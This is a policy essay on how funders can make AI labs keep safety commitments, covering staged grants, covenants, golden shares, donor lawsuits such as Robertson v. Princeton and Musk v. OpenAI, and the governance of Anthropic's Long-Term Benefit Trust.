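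If the lab skips a test, the funder withholds the next payment, either for good or until the lab complies. The lab then loses the money, the time spent replacing it, and perhaps the funder's public support. A lab that can replace the money in a week loses very little.

*The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) distinguishes two ways that venture capitalists stage their money. In milestone financing, the original contract lists targets, such as a prototype or a level of revenue, and the investor must pay if the company reaches them. In round financing, the two sides negotiate each payment when the company needs more money, and the investor can refuse. Round financing lets a funder change course if it later learns that it chose the wrong target, but it also lets the funder keep adding new demands, which milestone financing protects a lab against.

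Philanthropic funders often give grants to new recipients in stages. In its *Request for proposals* for AI governance work, Open Philanthropy said it typically starts with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then considers a renewal, possibly a larger one. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year, was five times the top of that range.

### Limits on spending and conditions on conduct

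A funder can set conditions on how a lab spends the grant or on how the whole lab behaves. *What sort of conditions should there be on aid?* draws the same distinction for development aid, between rules about how a country uses the money and demands that it reform its policies. Politicians and commentators tend to want both kinds of condition, while people who work in development mostly support neither.

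Limits on how a lab spends a grant are easy to audit but may change little, because the grant can replace money the lab would have spent anyway. Suppose a lab plans to spend $10 million of its own money on safety research this year, and a funder gives it $10 million that it may spend only on safety research. The lab can pay its safety team from the grant and spend its own $10 million on training a larger model. An auditor would find that the whole grant went to safety, even though the funder has in effect paid for the larger model.

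The restriction has more effect if the lab had planned to spend less on safety. If it had planned to spend $4 million, it would have to spend at least $10 million to use the whole grant. Safety research would gain $6 million, and the lab could spend the other $4 million on anything.

The funder could instead require the lab's total spending on safety to rise by $10 million from the previous year. But a fast-growing lab might have increased it by that much anyway, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have. The lab also has much freedom in deciding what counts as safety research. For example, it could include work that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, which may improve safety but also makes the chatbot easier to sell.

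A restricted grant has more effect when the recipient has little other money to reallocate. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a grant of about $2.6 million over three years to buy computing power for the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, one of the people OpenAI's board had considered as a director. A university group would probably have bought much less computing power without the grant.

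Conditions on conduct avoid the substitution problem because they apply to whatever the lab does, no matter whose money pays for it. They are also much harder to get, because a funder that supplies 1% of a lab's money would be asking for a say over all of the lab's work.

### How the leverage runs out

The table uses the example of a $30 million grant paid in three equal yearly installments. It compares the unpaid part with the other money available to the lab at the time.

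| Point in the grant | Still unpaid | Lab with $100 million | Lab with $1 billion | Lab with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first payment | $30 million | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| After the first payment | $20 million | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| After the second payment | $10 million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| After the third payment | $0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages give a sense of scale, but a lab deciding whether to comply would weigh the money it might lose against the cost of complying. If it cares only about money, it complies when:

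chance that the funder withholds × unpaid money > cost of complying

Suppose the condition is a delay for testing that costs each lab 1% of its other money, and each lab thinks there is an even chance that the funder would withhold payment if it refused. Before the first payment, a lab that refuses faces an expected loss of $15 million. That is enough to persuade the smallest lab, which would lose $1 million by waiting, and the middle one, which would lose $10 million, but not the largest, which would lose $100 million. After the first payment, the expected loss falls to $10 million, and the middle lab has no financial reason to prefer complying. After the second, it falls to $5 million, and only the smallest lab still complies.

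A grant condition can influence a lab while the lab is small, while much of the grant is unpaid, or when complying takes little work. Even a lab with $10 billion might send a funder its test reports to collect $10 million, if doing so took an engineer a few days. It would not delay a major product for that sum. A lab that breaks a condition also risks losing future grants, but that risk matters less as the lab raises money elsewhere.

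The funder can keep its leverage longer by paying more of the grant later. With payments of $5 million, $5 million and $20 million, two-thirds of the grant is still unpaid going into the final year. But a young lab needs money early, and a lab rich enough to wait will not care much about the $20 million. After the last payment, the funder needs another remedy, such as a promise it can enforce in court.

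All this is awkward for a safety funder, because a lab usually builds its most powerful models after it finds richer backers. Microsoft, for example, invested in OpenAI before the three-year grant from 2017 ended.

### What staging does for venture capitalists

Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors monitored companies more often in industries with few physical assets, heavy research spending and high market values relative to the assets on their books. In such industries, outsiders can't easily judge how the money is being used, and there is little to sell if the company fails. Gompers also found that investors kept the option to stop funding companies with little chance of going public. An AI lab's value lies mostly in its researchers and software, so this pattern suggests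 that investors would watch it closely.

Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors located farther from a company financed it in more rounds, with less money in each and less time between them. Staging seems to partly make up for being far away. By the same reasoning, a grantmaker with nobody on the board should pay in smaller installments than one whose director visits the lab every week.

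Bienz and Hirsch read the contracts for 464 funding rounds at 290 German companies between 1991 and 2004. Investors staged their money in 70% of the cases. Of these, 59% used only separate rounds, 17% used only milestones, and 24% used both. The two sides were more likely to agree on milestones when the entrepreneur would probably be in a weak position later, with few other sources of money. A lab that depends on one safety funder should want milestones for the same reason.

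Bienz and Hirsch also discuss a theory of "window dressing", in which an entrepreneur who might lose funding manipulates the information the investor sees. The problem is worst when the information is soft, and much of the evidence about AI safety is very soft. A lab can often choose which tests to run and how to describe a worrying result. Letts and Ryan heard from charities that had misled their funders under much milder pressure.

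This research explains when investors stage their money but doesn't show that staging changes what companies do. Investors can also respond to a missed target without cutting off the money, whereas a grantmaker usually has to choose between paying and leaving, and leaving may defund the safety team it wanted to support. Berlin notes that when targets are only an informal understanding, investors' concern for their reputation limits how hard they can press by threatening to withhold money.

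### What happened when the World Bank set conditions

From 1980 the World Bank made "adjustment loans" to governments that promised to reform their economic policies, for example by opening up trade or cutting deficits. The loans came in parts, with conditions attached. *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000) analyzed 220 of these programs. It measured success by the ratings of the Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the Bank's board and not to its managers. The evaluators asked whether reform had really happened, since a government could meet minor conditions without changing anything important. They judged that 36% of the programs had failed.

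Dollar and Svensson had detailed records for 182 of the loans.

| Average or share | 117 successful loans | 65 failed loans |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions per loan | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff weeks spent preparing | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent supervising | 69 | 101 |
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |

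Successful and failed loans had almost the same number of conditions. It also did not seem to matter whether the Bank asked for reforms before the first payment or later. Domestic politics mattered much more. A recently elected government that launched a reform had an estimated 95% chance of success, other things being equal, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years.

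The failed loans got about 50% more supervision than the successful ones, but the Bank put extra staff onto loans that were already in trouble, so this doesn't show that supervision caused failure. Dollar and Svensson corrected for this using factors, such as a country's population, that affected the Bank's effort but apparently not the outcome. They then found no relationship between the Bank's effort and success, although the corrected estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

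Nearly all these loans were paid out in full, even when governments had not met the conditions, which is discouraging for anyone designing a conditional grant. Dollar and Svensson quote a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency on the reasons. Agencies reward staff for disbursing money, and an unspent budget may shrink the following year. By the time anyone evaluates the results, most of the people responsible have moved to other jobs. Large US foundations face similar pressure because they must pay out a minimum amount each year.

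Berlinschi (2007) models another reason donors fail to carry out threats to withhold aid. A donor that carries out its threats earns a reputation that helps all its departments deal with every recipient, but the department that cuts off a country bears the whole burden of doing so and gets only part of that benefit. In the model, departments that decide for themselves pay regardless of reform, while a central decision-maker withholds the money from countries that don't reform. This result is theoretical, but a funder can easily take a precaution based on it. Someone other than the program officer who made the grant or the director who sits on the lab's board should decide whether to withhold a payment.

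Dollar and Svensson concluded that donors should look for governments that already want to reform, because donors can't create such governments. This advice is only partly useful to a safety funder. A grant to a careful lab may well do good, but conditions are most needed at labs that don't want to be careful.

A condition can still help a willing recipient. A finance minister who wants to cut a subsidy can tell angry colleagues that the country will lose its loan otherwise. A lab's chief executive could use a grant condition the same way with impatient investors, if the grant were large enough that losing it would matter. Dollar and Svensson could not test this, because every program in their data included a loan. Morrissey (2002), in *Recipient Governments’ Willingness and Ability to Meet Aid Conditionality*, agrees that conditions will not produce lasting reform in an unwilling country,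 but argues that aid has had some beneficial influence on policy.

### Paying for results

A funder can also wait and pay only for results. Svensson (2003), in *Why conditional aid does not work*, proposed that donors commit money to a group of countries and divide it later according to how well each has done. Refusing money to one country would then mean giving more to another, so officials would not have to explain an unspent budget. Svensson recognized problems with the proposal, including that recipients might collude and that aid managers might resist losing their discretion.

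A funder could try this with three labs by promising them $30 million in total, divided according to their results on an agreed set of safety tests. Labs compete hard enough that collusion seems unlikely, but they might train their models to do well on those particular tests.

Payment for results has changed behavior in health care. In a 2011 *Lancet* paper, Paulin Basinga and colleagues evaluated a Rwandan scheme across 166 health facilities. Some received a payment for each service they provided, while the comparison group received a similar amount of extra money regardless of how many services it provided. Births in the facilities paid per service rose by 23% relative to the comparison group, and preventive visits by children under two rose by 56%. But the scheme did not increase the number of women who completed four prenatal visits or the number of children who received all their vaccinations.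 It worked best for services that paid well and took little effort. A lab paid this way would probably respond similarly, by running more of the tests that are cheap to run.

### Conditions that funders have placed on AI labs

Most of the published grants that come close to this restrict how the recipient spends the money but set no conditions on its conduct. Open Philanthropy was willing to consider restricted grants for projects inside for-profit companies, but expected them to be rare for logistical reasons. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program* reproduces the record of one, a $223,569 grant to Conjecture, an AI safety startup, to host a machine learning training course. The 2017 grant to OpenAI was general support. No safety funder appears to have published a grant that makes payment to a leading lab depend on how the lab tests or releases its models.

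The closest thing to a test is Elon Musk's decision to stop funding OpenAI. According to *How Elon Musk Squeezed OpenAI*, Musk was then the lab's main source of money, and he stopped his quarterly payments in spring 2017, though he seems to have announced the pause only that August. In an email shown at the later trial, Musk's aide Jared Birchall wrote that funding was on pause until the other founders "came to terms on the right path moving forward" (Lopatto, 2026).

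The others still refused to give Musk control of the planned for-profit company. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that he then left the board within six months but kept paying for office space until 2020. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* puts his total contribution at roughly $38 million.

Musk had a board seat and gave twice as much money a year as Open Philanthropy, but he still did not get the control of OpenAI he asked for. The case is a poor guide to how OpenAI would have treated a modest safety condition, because control was a much larger demand and the founders could hope to find the money elsewhere. It does show that a lab may prefer losing its largest donor to accepting a condition it hates. Withholding money also carries a risk, because the lab then has to look for other backers, as OpenAI did before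 it eventually found Microsoft, and they may care less about safety.

### Two sample conditions

A funder that wanted to make its payments depend on a lab's conduct might write this:

> At least 30 days before releasing any model that cost more than $50 million in computing power to train, the lab will give the evaluator named in this agreement full access to the version it plans to release. Within ten days after the release, the evaluator will tell the funder in writing whether it had that access. If the evaluator did not have that access, the funder will not make the next payment.

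Or it might write this:

> The lab will give appropriate priority to safety and will not release models that pose unreasonable risks.

An outsider could tell whether the lab broke the first condition from a computing bill, two dates and a letter. Whether it broke the second would be disputed, because researchers inside a single lab disagree about which risks are unreasonable, and the lab could always find some who thought its latest model was fine. The funder's staff, who would rather not end the grant, would probably accept the lab's explanation.

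But the first condition covers much less. The lab could give the evaluator full access, read an alarming report and release the model anyway. It could keep the computing bill at $49 million, or use the model inside the company for months before releasing it. The funder could close some of these gaps, for instance by counting internal use as a release and requiring the lab to publish the evaluator's report. It should also let the evaluator decide whether a model falls under the condition. OpenAI's directors and Sam Altman later fell out partly over whether one of its models had needed a safety review.

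The second condition is closer to what the funder wants. A director could argue for it at a board meeting without having to prove a breach, but it would be a weak basis for withholding $10 million.

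## Covenants, licenses and donors' lawsuits

A funder with no more money to withhold can still rely on a covenant, a binding promise in a funding contract with a remedy if the lab breaks it. A covenant can last for decades and doesn't depend on who sits on the board. But it is worth little unless somebody has the right to sue over it, can afford to, and can get a court to order a meaningful remedy.

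### Who can enforce a promise, and how

Once a charity accepts a gift, the money belongs to the charity, and traditionally only a state's attorney general, not the donor, could sue over its misuse. Kansas, Kentucky, Georgia and Montana have relaxed this rule by passing a Donor Intent Protection Act, which lets donors sue over written restrictions on endowed gifts, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch*, which supports such laws. Elsewhere, a funder's best option is to include a right to sue in the grant agreement.

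The table lists promises that a funder could ask a lab for, and assumes that the agreement lets the funder sue.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | What a court can order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on how the lab uses the money | Funder or attorney general | Return of misspent money to its purpose | The lab can shift its own money elsewhere |
| Audit and access rights | Funder or a named inspector | Opening of records or premises | The lab decides what to write down |
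| Veto over a change of legal form | Whoever holds the veto | A halt to the change | The holder may learn of it too late |
| Repayment if the lab breaks its word | Funder | Payment of the agreed sum | A rich lab can simply pay |
| License that the funder can use after a breach | Funder | Recognition of the license and delivery of promised materials | The funder may lack the skills to use it |
| Special share with a single veto | The shareholder | Cancellation of decisions made without its consent | It covers only the decisions listed |

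Courts usually remedy a broken contract by awarding enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. When a lab skips a promised safety test, a judge can't easily put a dollar value on the funder's loss, so the funder would rather have an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The agreement can state that money would be an inadequate remedy, which helps but doesn't bind the judge. The two sides can also agree on a sum in advance, but courts won't enforce one that looks like a punishment instead of a fair estimate of the loss.

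A repayment clause is simpler to enforce but may be cheap to break. Suppose a lab must return a $30 million grant with 10% annual interest if it abandons its nonprofit form. After eight years it would owe about $64 million, a small sum for a lab that expects to raise billions by changing its form. A claim on 1% of the new company would grow with the lab, but it is close to owning shares, and the lab would probably want to charge for it accordingly.

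A veto over a change of legal form also has to cover transfers of assets. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, when OpenAI set up its for-profit company, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Because the nonprofit remained a nonprofit throughout, a clause that only barred it from converting would have allowed the transfer.

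### Licenses that funders have used

The Gates Foundation attaches "global access" terms to its grants and to its investments in companies. The recipient promises to make what the money produces widely available, at an affordable price, to the people the foundation wants to help. The foundation's *Global Access Statement* requires recipients to pass these commitments on to subcontractors, so a recipient can't escape them by hiring someone else to do the work.

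A grant agreement on the website of Swissmedic, the Swiss medicines regulator, contains the foundation's "humanitarian license", a permanent, royalty-free right to make and sell whatever the grant produces, and to let others do so. The license also covers technology that the recipient already owned and built into the result. Because the recipient grants it at the outset, the foundation doesn't have to ask a court to transfer anything later.

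The foundation has gone to court over such terms at least once. KEI's *Gates Foundation v. Teachscape* describes the foundation's 2015 suit against an education company that had worked on a $70 million study of good teaching. Under the contract, the foundation owned the results, and Teachscape needed its consent to seek patents on them. According to the complaint, Teachscape asked for permission, was refused, and applied for patents anyway. The foundation sued in May, and they settled in June. KEI, which campaigns for wider access to inventions, reports that the foundation was happy with the outcome.

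The wording probably explains much of the speed. Public records could settle whether Teachscape had filed patent applications without consent. A dispute over whether a company had charged an "affordable" price would have taken much longer.

The terms faced a harder test during the COVID-19 pandemic. Common Dreams (2021) criticized the foundation's 2015 investment in the vaccine company CureVac. The investment had at one point made the foundation CureVac's second-largest shareholder, and it let the foundation nominate a member of the supervisory board. In November 2020 CureVac agreed to supply up to 405 million doses to the European Commission, which could raise the value of the foundation's shares while rich countries got the vaccine first. CureVac later abandoned that vaccine after a disappointing trial, so nobody learned whether the foundation's seat or its contract would have secured doses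 for poor countries.

ImpactAlpha's *Linchpin of Gates Foundation's health strategies* argues that the agreements failed in the pandemic more generally. It also says the foundation has a right, and under US tax law an obligation, to claw back an investment that no longer serves a charitable purpose. That remedy is poorly suited to an emergency, because taking money back from a vaccine maker does not produce vaccines.

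Disease charities often bargain for rights over the drugs they help fund. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation spent about $150 million on research at Vertex Pharmaceuticals in return for royalties, which it sold for $3.3 billion in 2014. The foundation had no control over the prices of the resulting drugs, and the first cost about $300,000 a year. Some of its contracts also contain an "interruption license", which gives it rights to a drug if the company stops developing it. In 2009 Altus Pharmaceuticals stopped developing a digestive enzyme treatment that the foundation had helped fund. The license let the foundation obtain the rights and license them to another company, Alnara, which continued the project and sought approval from the US regulator. The regulator did not approve the drug.

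A safety funder should be careful about copying these licenses, because they spread a useful product to more people, and the funder may want fewer people to have a dangerous model. A right to publish a lab's safety tools if the lab stopped maintaining them would make sense. But the funder couldn't responsibly use a right to the model itself, and the lab would know that.

### One share with a veto

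A special share, often called a golden share, lets its holder block specified decisions, however few other shares it owns. In the best-known private example, the news agency Reuters gave a single Founders Share to a separate company when it went public in 1984. That company's directors had to protect the agency's independence. The share could outvote all the others on any change to the rules protecting that independence, one of which stopped any investor from building up a large stake.

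The rule mattered when the Thomson Corporation bought Reuters in 2008. The Thomson family's company would own a majority of the combined business, far above the limit, so the deal needed the consent of the Founders Share's directors. They consented, and their power to refuse secured a promise from the family company to support the agency's principles when Reuters' other owners simply wanted to sell.

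A safety funder's share could carry a veto over a merger, a move of assets or a change to the lab's stated purpose. The veto would cover few daily decisions, so the lab could still rush its models out. A nonprofit has no shares, but its charter can give a named outsider a similar veto by requiring their consent to certain amendments.

The funder would also have to decide who holds the share. A foundation can close, change its priorities or come to depend on donors with stakes in a rival lab. Reuters used a company with no other business to hold its share, but that company's directors still had to judge whether the Thomson deal protected the agency.

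### Three seats out of seven at Princeton

The Robertson family had both board seats and a written restriction, so its dispute with Princeton University is unusually useful for comparing the two. In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heir to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million to create the Robertson Foundation, which paid for a graduate program at Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School. Under the foundation's certificate of incorporation, the school was to prepare people for government service, with particular emphasis on international affairs.

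Princeton appointed four of the foundation's seven trustees and the family appointed three. Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008) explains that tax law required the university to hold a majority because the foundation was a "supporting organization", a charity that exists to fund another charity. If the university's four trustees voted together, the family's seats had no voting power (a Shapley-Shubik index of zero).

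For decades this hardly mattered. Marie's husband, Charles, chaired the board for 20 years, until his death in 1981, and mostly did without formal votes. Ollwerther's *Robertson lawsuit settled* reports that Princeton's president, Shirley Tilghman, later said the arrangement works while the original donor can sit at the table and explain what he wants. Charles's influence came mostly from being the donor, and his son William did not inherit it.

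The break came over who should manage the endowment. A committee of volunteer trustees that included William had been investing the nearly $500 million, and in 2002 the board decided to hire professionals. William opposed a plan to use the university's own investment company, Princo. He, his two sisters and a relative who was also a trustee sued that July. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Terms of Endowment* (2007) reports that the board spent more than a year considering other firms and then chose Princo anyway.

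By then the family was challenging how Princeton had spent the gift over four decades. An expert the family hired counted $207 million of spending outside the foundation's purpose. William also said that Princeton had taken $13 million for a building in 2001 without telling the family's trustees. He wanted Princeton to lose the endowment, then worth about $880 million, and pay about $500 million more, so that he could fund students at other universities.

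Princeton replied that it had kept William informed about the building for five years and had charged the foundation $235 million less than it could have. It did return $782,375 after admitting that it had not properly disclosed some spending on students in other departments.

In October 2007 Judge Neil Shuster ruled on seven motions. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Princeton lawsuit puts spotlight on nonprofit governance issue*, the family had argued that the university's trustees had a conflict of interest whenever they did business for the foundation, because they were also trustees or officers of Princeton. Shuster disagreed, because everyone had known from the start that Princeton would control the board. He would defer to its trustees' decisions unless the family proved a specific conflict or breach of duty. IU McKinney School of Law notes that he applied the flexible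 rules of corporate law instead of the stricter law of trusts.

The family still had some strong arguments. The judge did not rule out taking all the money away from Princeton, though Princeton University's *Judge issues preliminary rulings in Robertson Foundation lawsuit* (2007) quotes him as reserving that for "the most egregious and nefarious of circumstances". He also said that deliberately hiding important information from the foundation's board would be disloyal, a point the family's lawyer stressed in the Washington Examiner's *Princeton faces trial on charges of violating donor intent*.

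The donors' failure to object earlier hurt their case. William had been a trustee since 1974 and, according to Princeton University's *Princeton U. Expounds on Lawsuit's Lessons* (2009), never cast a dissenting vote before he sued. The judge barred claims over building depreciation from before 1996 because the accounts had disclosed it every year. William said he had not grasped the scale of the problem until his lawyers studied the finances. That may be true, but a director who attends annual meetings for 28 years without objecting has trouble complaining later.

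The two sides settled in December 2008, six weeks before the trial was due. They dissolved the foundation, and Princeton took sole control of its assets, which the university assumed were still worth at least $700 million after falling in the financial crisis. The money stayed restricted to the same graduate program. The foundation's assets could cover the cost of all the other terms, which Ollwerther lists.

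| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| The family's legal costs | $40 million |
| A new family foundation for students entering government service | $50 million |
| Interest on that $50 million, if Princeton did not pay early | just over $10 million |
| Princeton's legal costs beyond its insurance | about $25 million |

These add up to about $125 million, or 18% of the assumed $700 million. About $65 million of it went to legal costs, which was nearly twice the original gift before adjusting for inflation. The family got about 7% of the assets, before interest, to spend on government service elsewhere. Princeton's general counsel said the family had never asked for less than seven times the final terms.

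The family's trustees never won a disputed vote, and the settlement eliminated their seats. The seats' main value was legal. Princeton's secretary, Robert Durkee, complained that the foundation's structure gave the family standing to sue, which donors of restricted gifts ordinarily lack. The seats also gave the family access to the accounts, though its trustees made little use of that access for decades.

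The restriction gave the family grounds to sue, and it survived the settlement, though the family can no longer enforce it from inside. But the certificate did not say how many graduates had to enter government, so both sides could claim to be honoring it. A requirement that, say, half the graduates take government jobs within two years would have given the family a much simpler case to prove, although Princeton might never have accepted it.

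Few donors could afford such a lawsuit. The family paid for it through the Banbury Fund, its private foundation, whose assets fell from about $50 million to less than $20 million. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Tiger's Intent* advises donors to give through an intermediary that releases money only while the recipient adheres to the gift's purpose. For an AI lab, this would mean a grant paid in stages by an independent intermediary.

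### What Elon Musk could enforce

When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, he had no board seat and no clear written restriction on his donations. He had given roughly $38 million, of which $12.7 million was office rent. Musk said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and he cited emails, conversations and OpenAI's founding documents as evidence.

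Musk brought 26 claims, and four against OpenAI's side survived until shortly before the trial. Three of the claims dismissed earlier were on behalf of the nonprofit. The court ruled that Musk had no standing to bring them, according to OpenAI (2026).

He might have had standing if he had still been a director. California law lets a nonprofit's directors sue over a breach of its charitable trust, the legal obligation to use its assets for their stated purpose. It gives the same right to someone with a contractual claim on those assets, and a well-drafted repayment clause could give a funder such a claim. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a director who has already sued does not lose that right when the board later drops them. A board seat can therefore let a funder's director start a lawsuit that the board can't end by dropping the director.

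Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless let Musk sue as a donor. OpenAI (2025) had argued that he did not make the cash donations himself, because the money had passed through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at other charities that a donor can advise but not control. In her January 2026 order, she held that giving through these funds did not deprive him of standing. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue over a medical professorship he had endowed at UCLA. The terms of that gift required it to move to another university if UCLA did not meet them.

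That donor had put the terms in writing. Musk had to show that his donations had any terms, since a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no separate trust. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had donated without conditions (Michigan Public, 2026). Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant would have faced the same objection, because it was general support.

This uncertainty hurt Musk's case before the trial. In November 2024 he asked the court to halt OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. The judge refused in March 2025, saying it was a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). OpenAI restructured before the trial began. Musk would have had a much better chance of stopping it in time if OpenAI had signed a promise not to change form without his consent.

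Musk had evidence that could embarrass OpenAI. In November 2017, after Greg Brockman and Sam Altman assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote privately, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. The judge thought the evidence was strong enough to send the fraud claims to trial, but Musk dropped them on April 25, 2026, days before the trial started, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

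That left the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. If Musk had won, the court could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to break up the for-profit company.

The jury never reached those questions. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, it found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

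The trust claim had a three-year limit, so the question was what Musk knew, or should have known, before August 2021. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Microsoft's first investment was public that July. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, he said the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on investors' profits.

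Gradual change is a problem for any donor who relies on a general understanding. If the donor sues at the first worrying sign, the lab can say that nothing has happened yet, but if the donor waits until the change is obvious, the lab can say that the signs were there years ago. A covenant can reduce this risk by naming the event that counts as a breach and requiring the lab to give notice of it. It can also require the lab to certify each year that it has complied, so that a false certificate is a new breach with its own deadline for suing.

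The lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over internal documents and its former directors to testify, which Musk's donations and his old board seat had not done. But it took one of the world's richest people 21 months to get from the federal complaint to the verdict, and a grantmaker might reasonably prefer to spend the legal fees on research.

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders had more bargaining power than most grantmakers have, because Google wanted to buy their company. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Before the sale, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman got Google to agree to an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. They also reportedly secured a ban on military uses.

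Google never published the agreement or a list of the board's members. The board reportedly met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX, and then lapsed. DeepMind's founders spent several years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021 and left oversight largely to a group of its own executives.

It is hard to see who would have enforced the agreement, whatever it said. DeepMind could hardly sue its owner. The founders might have had a claim as sellers, but they worked for Google and needed its money and computing power for their research. If they had insisted on giving an outside trust one share in DeepMind, with a veto over military contracts, someone who did not depend on Google could have gone to court.

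## Safety directors chosen by a trust or a controlling foundation

Anthropic and OpenAI have each built safety oversight into their governance without relying on an outside funder. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints all the company's directors, and a committee of the foundation's board can halt a release. These powers don't expire when a grant ends, but their value depends on who exercises them and whether anyone can overrule those people.

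### What Anthropic's early investors got

Several of Anthropic's first backers worried about AI safety, but they seem to have had little formal say in the company. Jaan Tallinn led its 2021 funding round, though it is unclear whether he had any right to choose a director. Dustin Moskovitz was only a board observer, and FTX's shares carried no votes.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024, came closest to being a funder's director. It is unclear who elected him or whether Open Philanthropy had any claim to the seat, and there is no known decision that he changed. As he left, the trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps.

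Holders of Anthropic's voting preferred shares elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's guide to the company before it went public. An early safety investor with such shares could vote for that director, but so could everyone who invested later.

An earlier version of Anthropic's charter gave the investors' director an unusual power. Certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means five votes, so a bare majority of four would have needed the investors' director to agree. A confidential agreement listed the decisions the rule covered. Anthropic later removed the rule from its charter. A safety-minded lead investor might have asked for this kind of right in 2021, when Anthropic was small and needed the money.

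When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the founders gained control of every seat that the trust doesn't fill.

| Who elects the directors | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 (one seat vacant in October) | 4 |
| Common shareholders | 2 (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | No separate seats |
| Voting preferred shareholders | 1 (Yasmin Razavi) | No separate seats |
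| All voting shareholders, with the founders' share casting 50.1% of the votes | No seats | 3 |

Early investors who kept their ordinary voting shares now have one vote per share, like any public shareholder. According to Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), Anthropic warned buyers of these shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote.

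### One share for the trust and one for the founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one share of a special class, Class T. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, explains that this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no claim on profits and no vote on other shareholder questions.

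The trust gained its power to elect directors gradually. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a plan under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic arranged for the trust's influence to grow, whereas most funders lose influence as a lab raises money from others.

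A company owned by the seven co-founders also holds a special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide, however many new shares Anthropic issues. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

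On paper, the trust has far more power than a lone funder's director. A bloc of four directors on a board of seven can carry any ordinary vote. The trust can also refill its seats, so its influence doesn't depend on one person. But it must act through directors who owe loyalty to Anthropic and must balance profit against the public benefit. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

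If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the directors to stop the release. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace the four they had elected, but the new directors might not act in time. Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would help if the trustees were ready to act on the warning.

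It is also unclear whether a decision about a release would reach the board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a decision.

The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is vacant. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and by early October the trust had not replaced him, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the two groups had voted as blocs, the trust's directors would have lost any vote in which he broke the tie, though they would have won with all four seats filled. No public dispute split the board this way, but the trust lacked a majority for at least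 four months. Vacancies on OpenAI's board also made Sam Altman's removal possible in 2023.

### Who can overrule the trust

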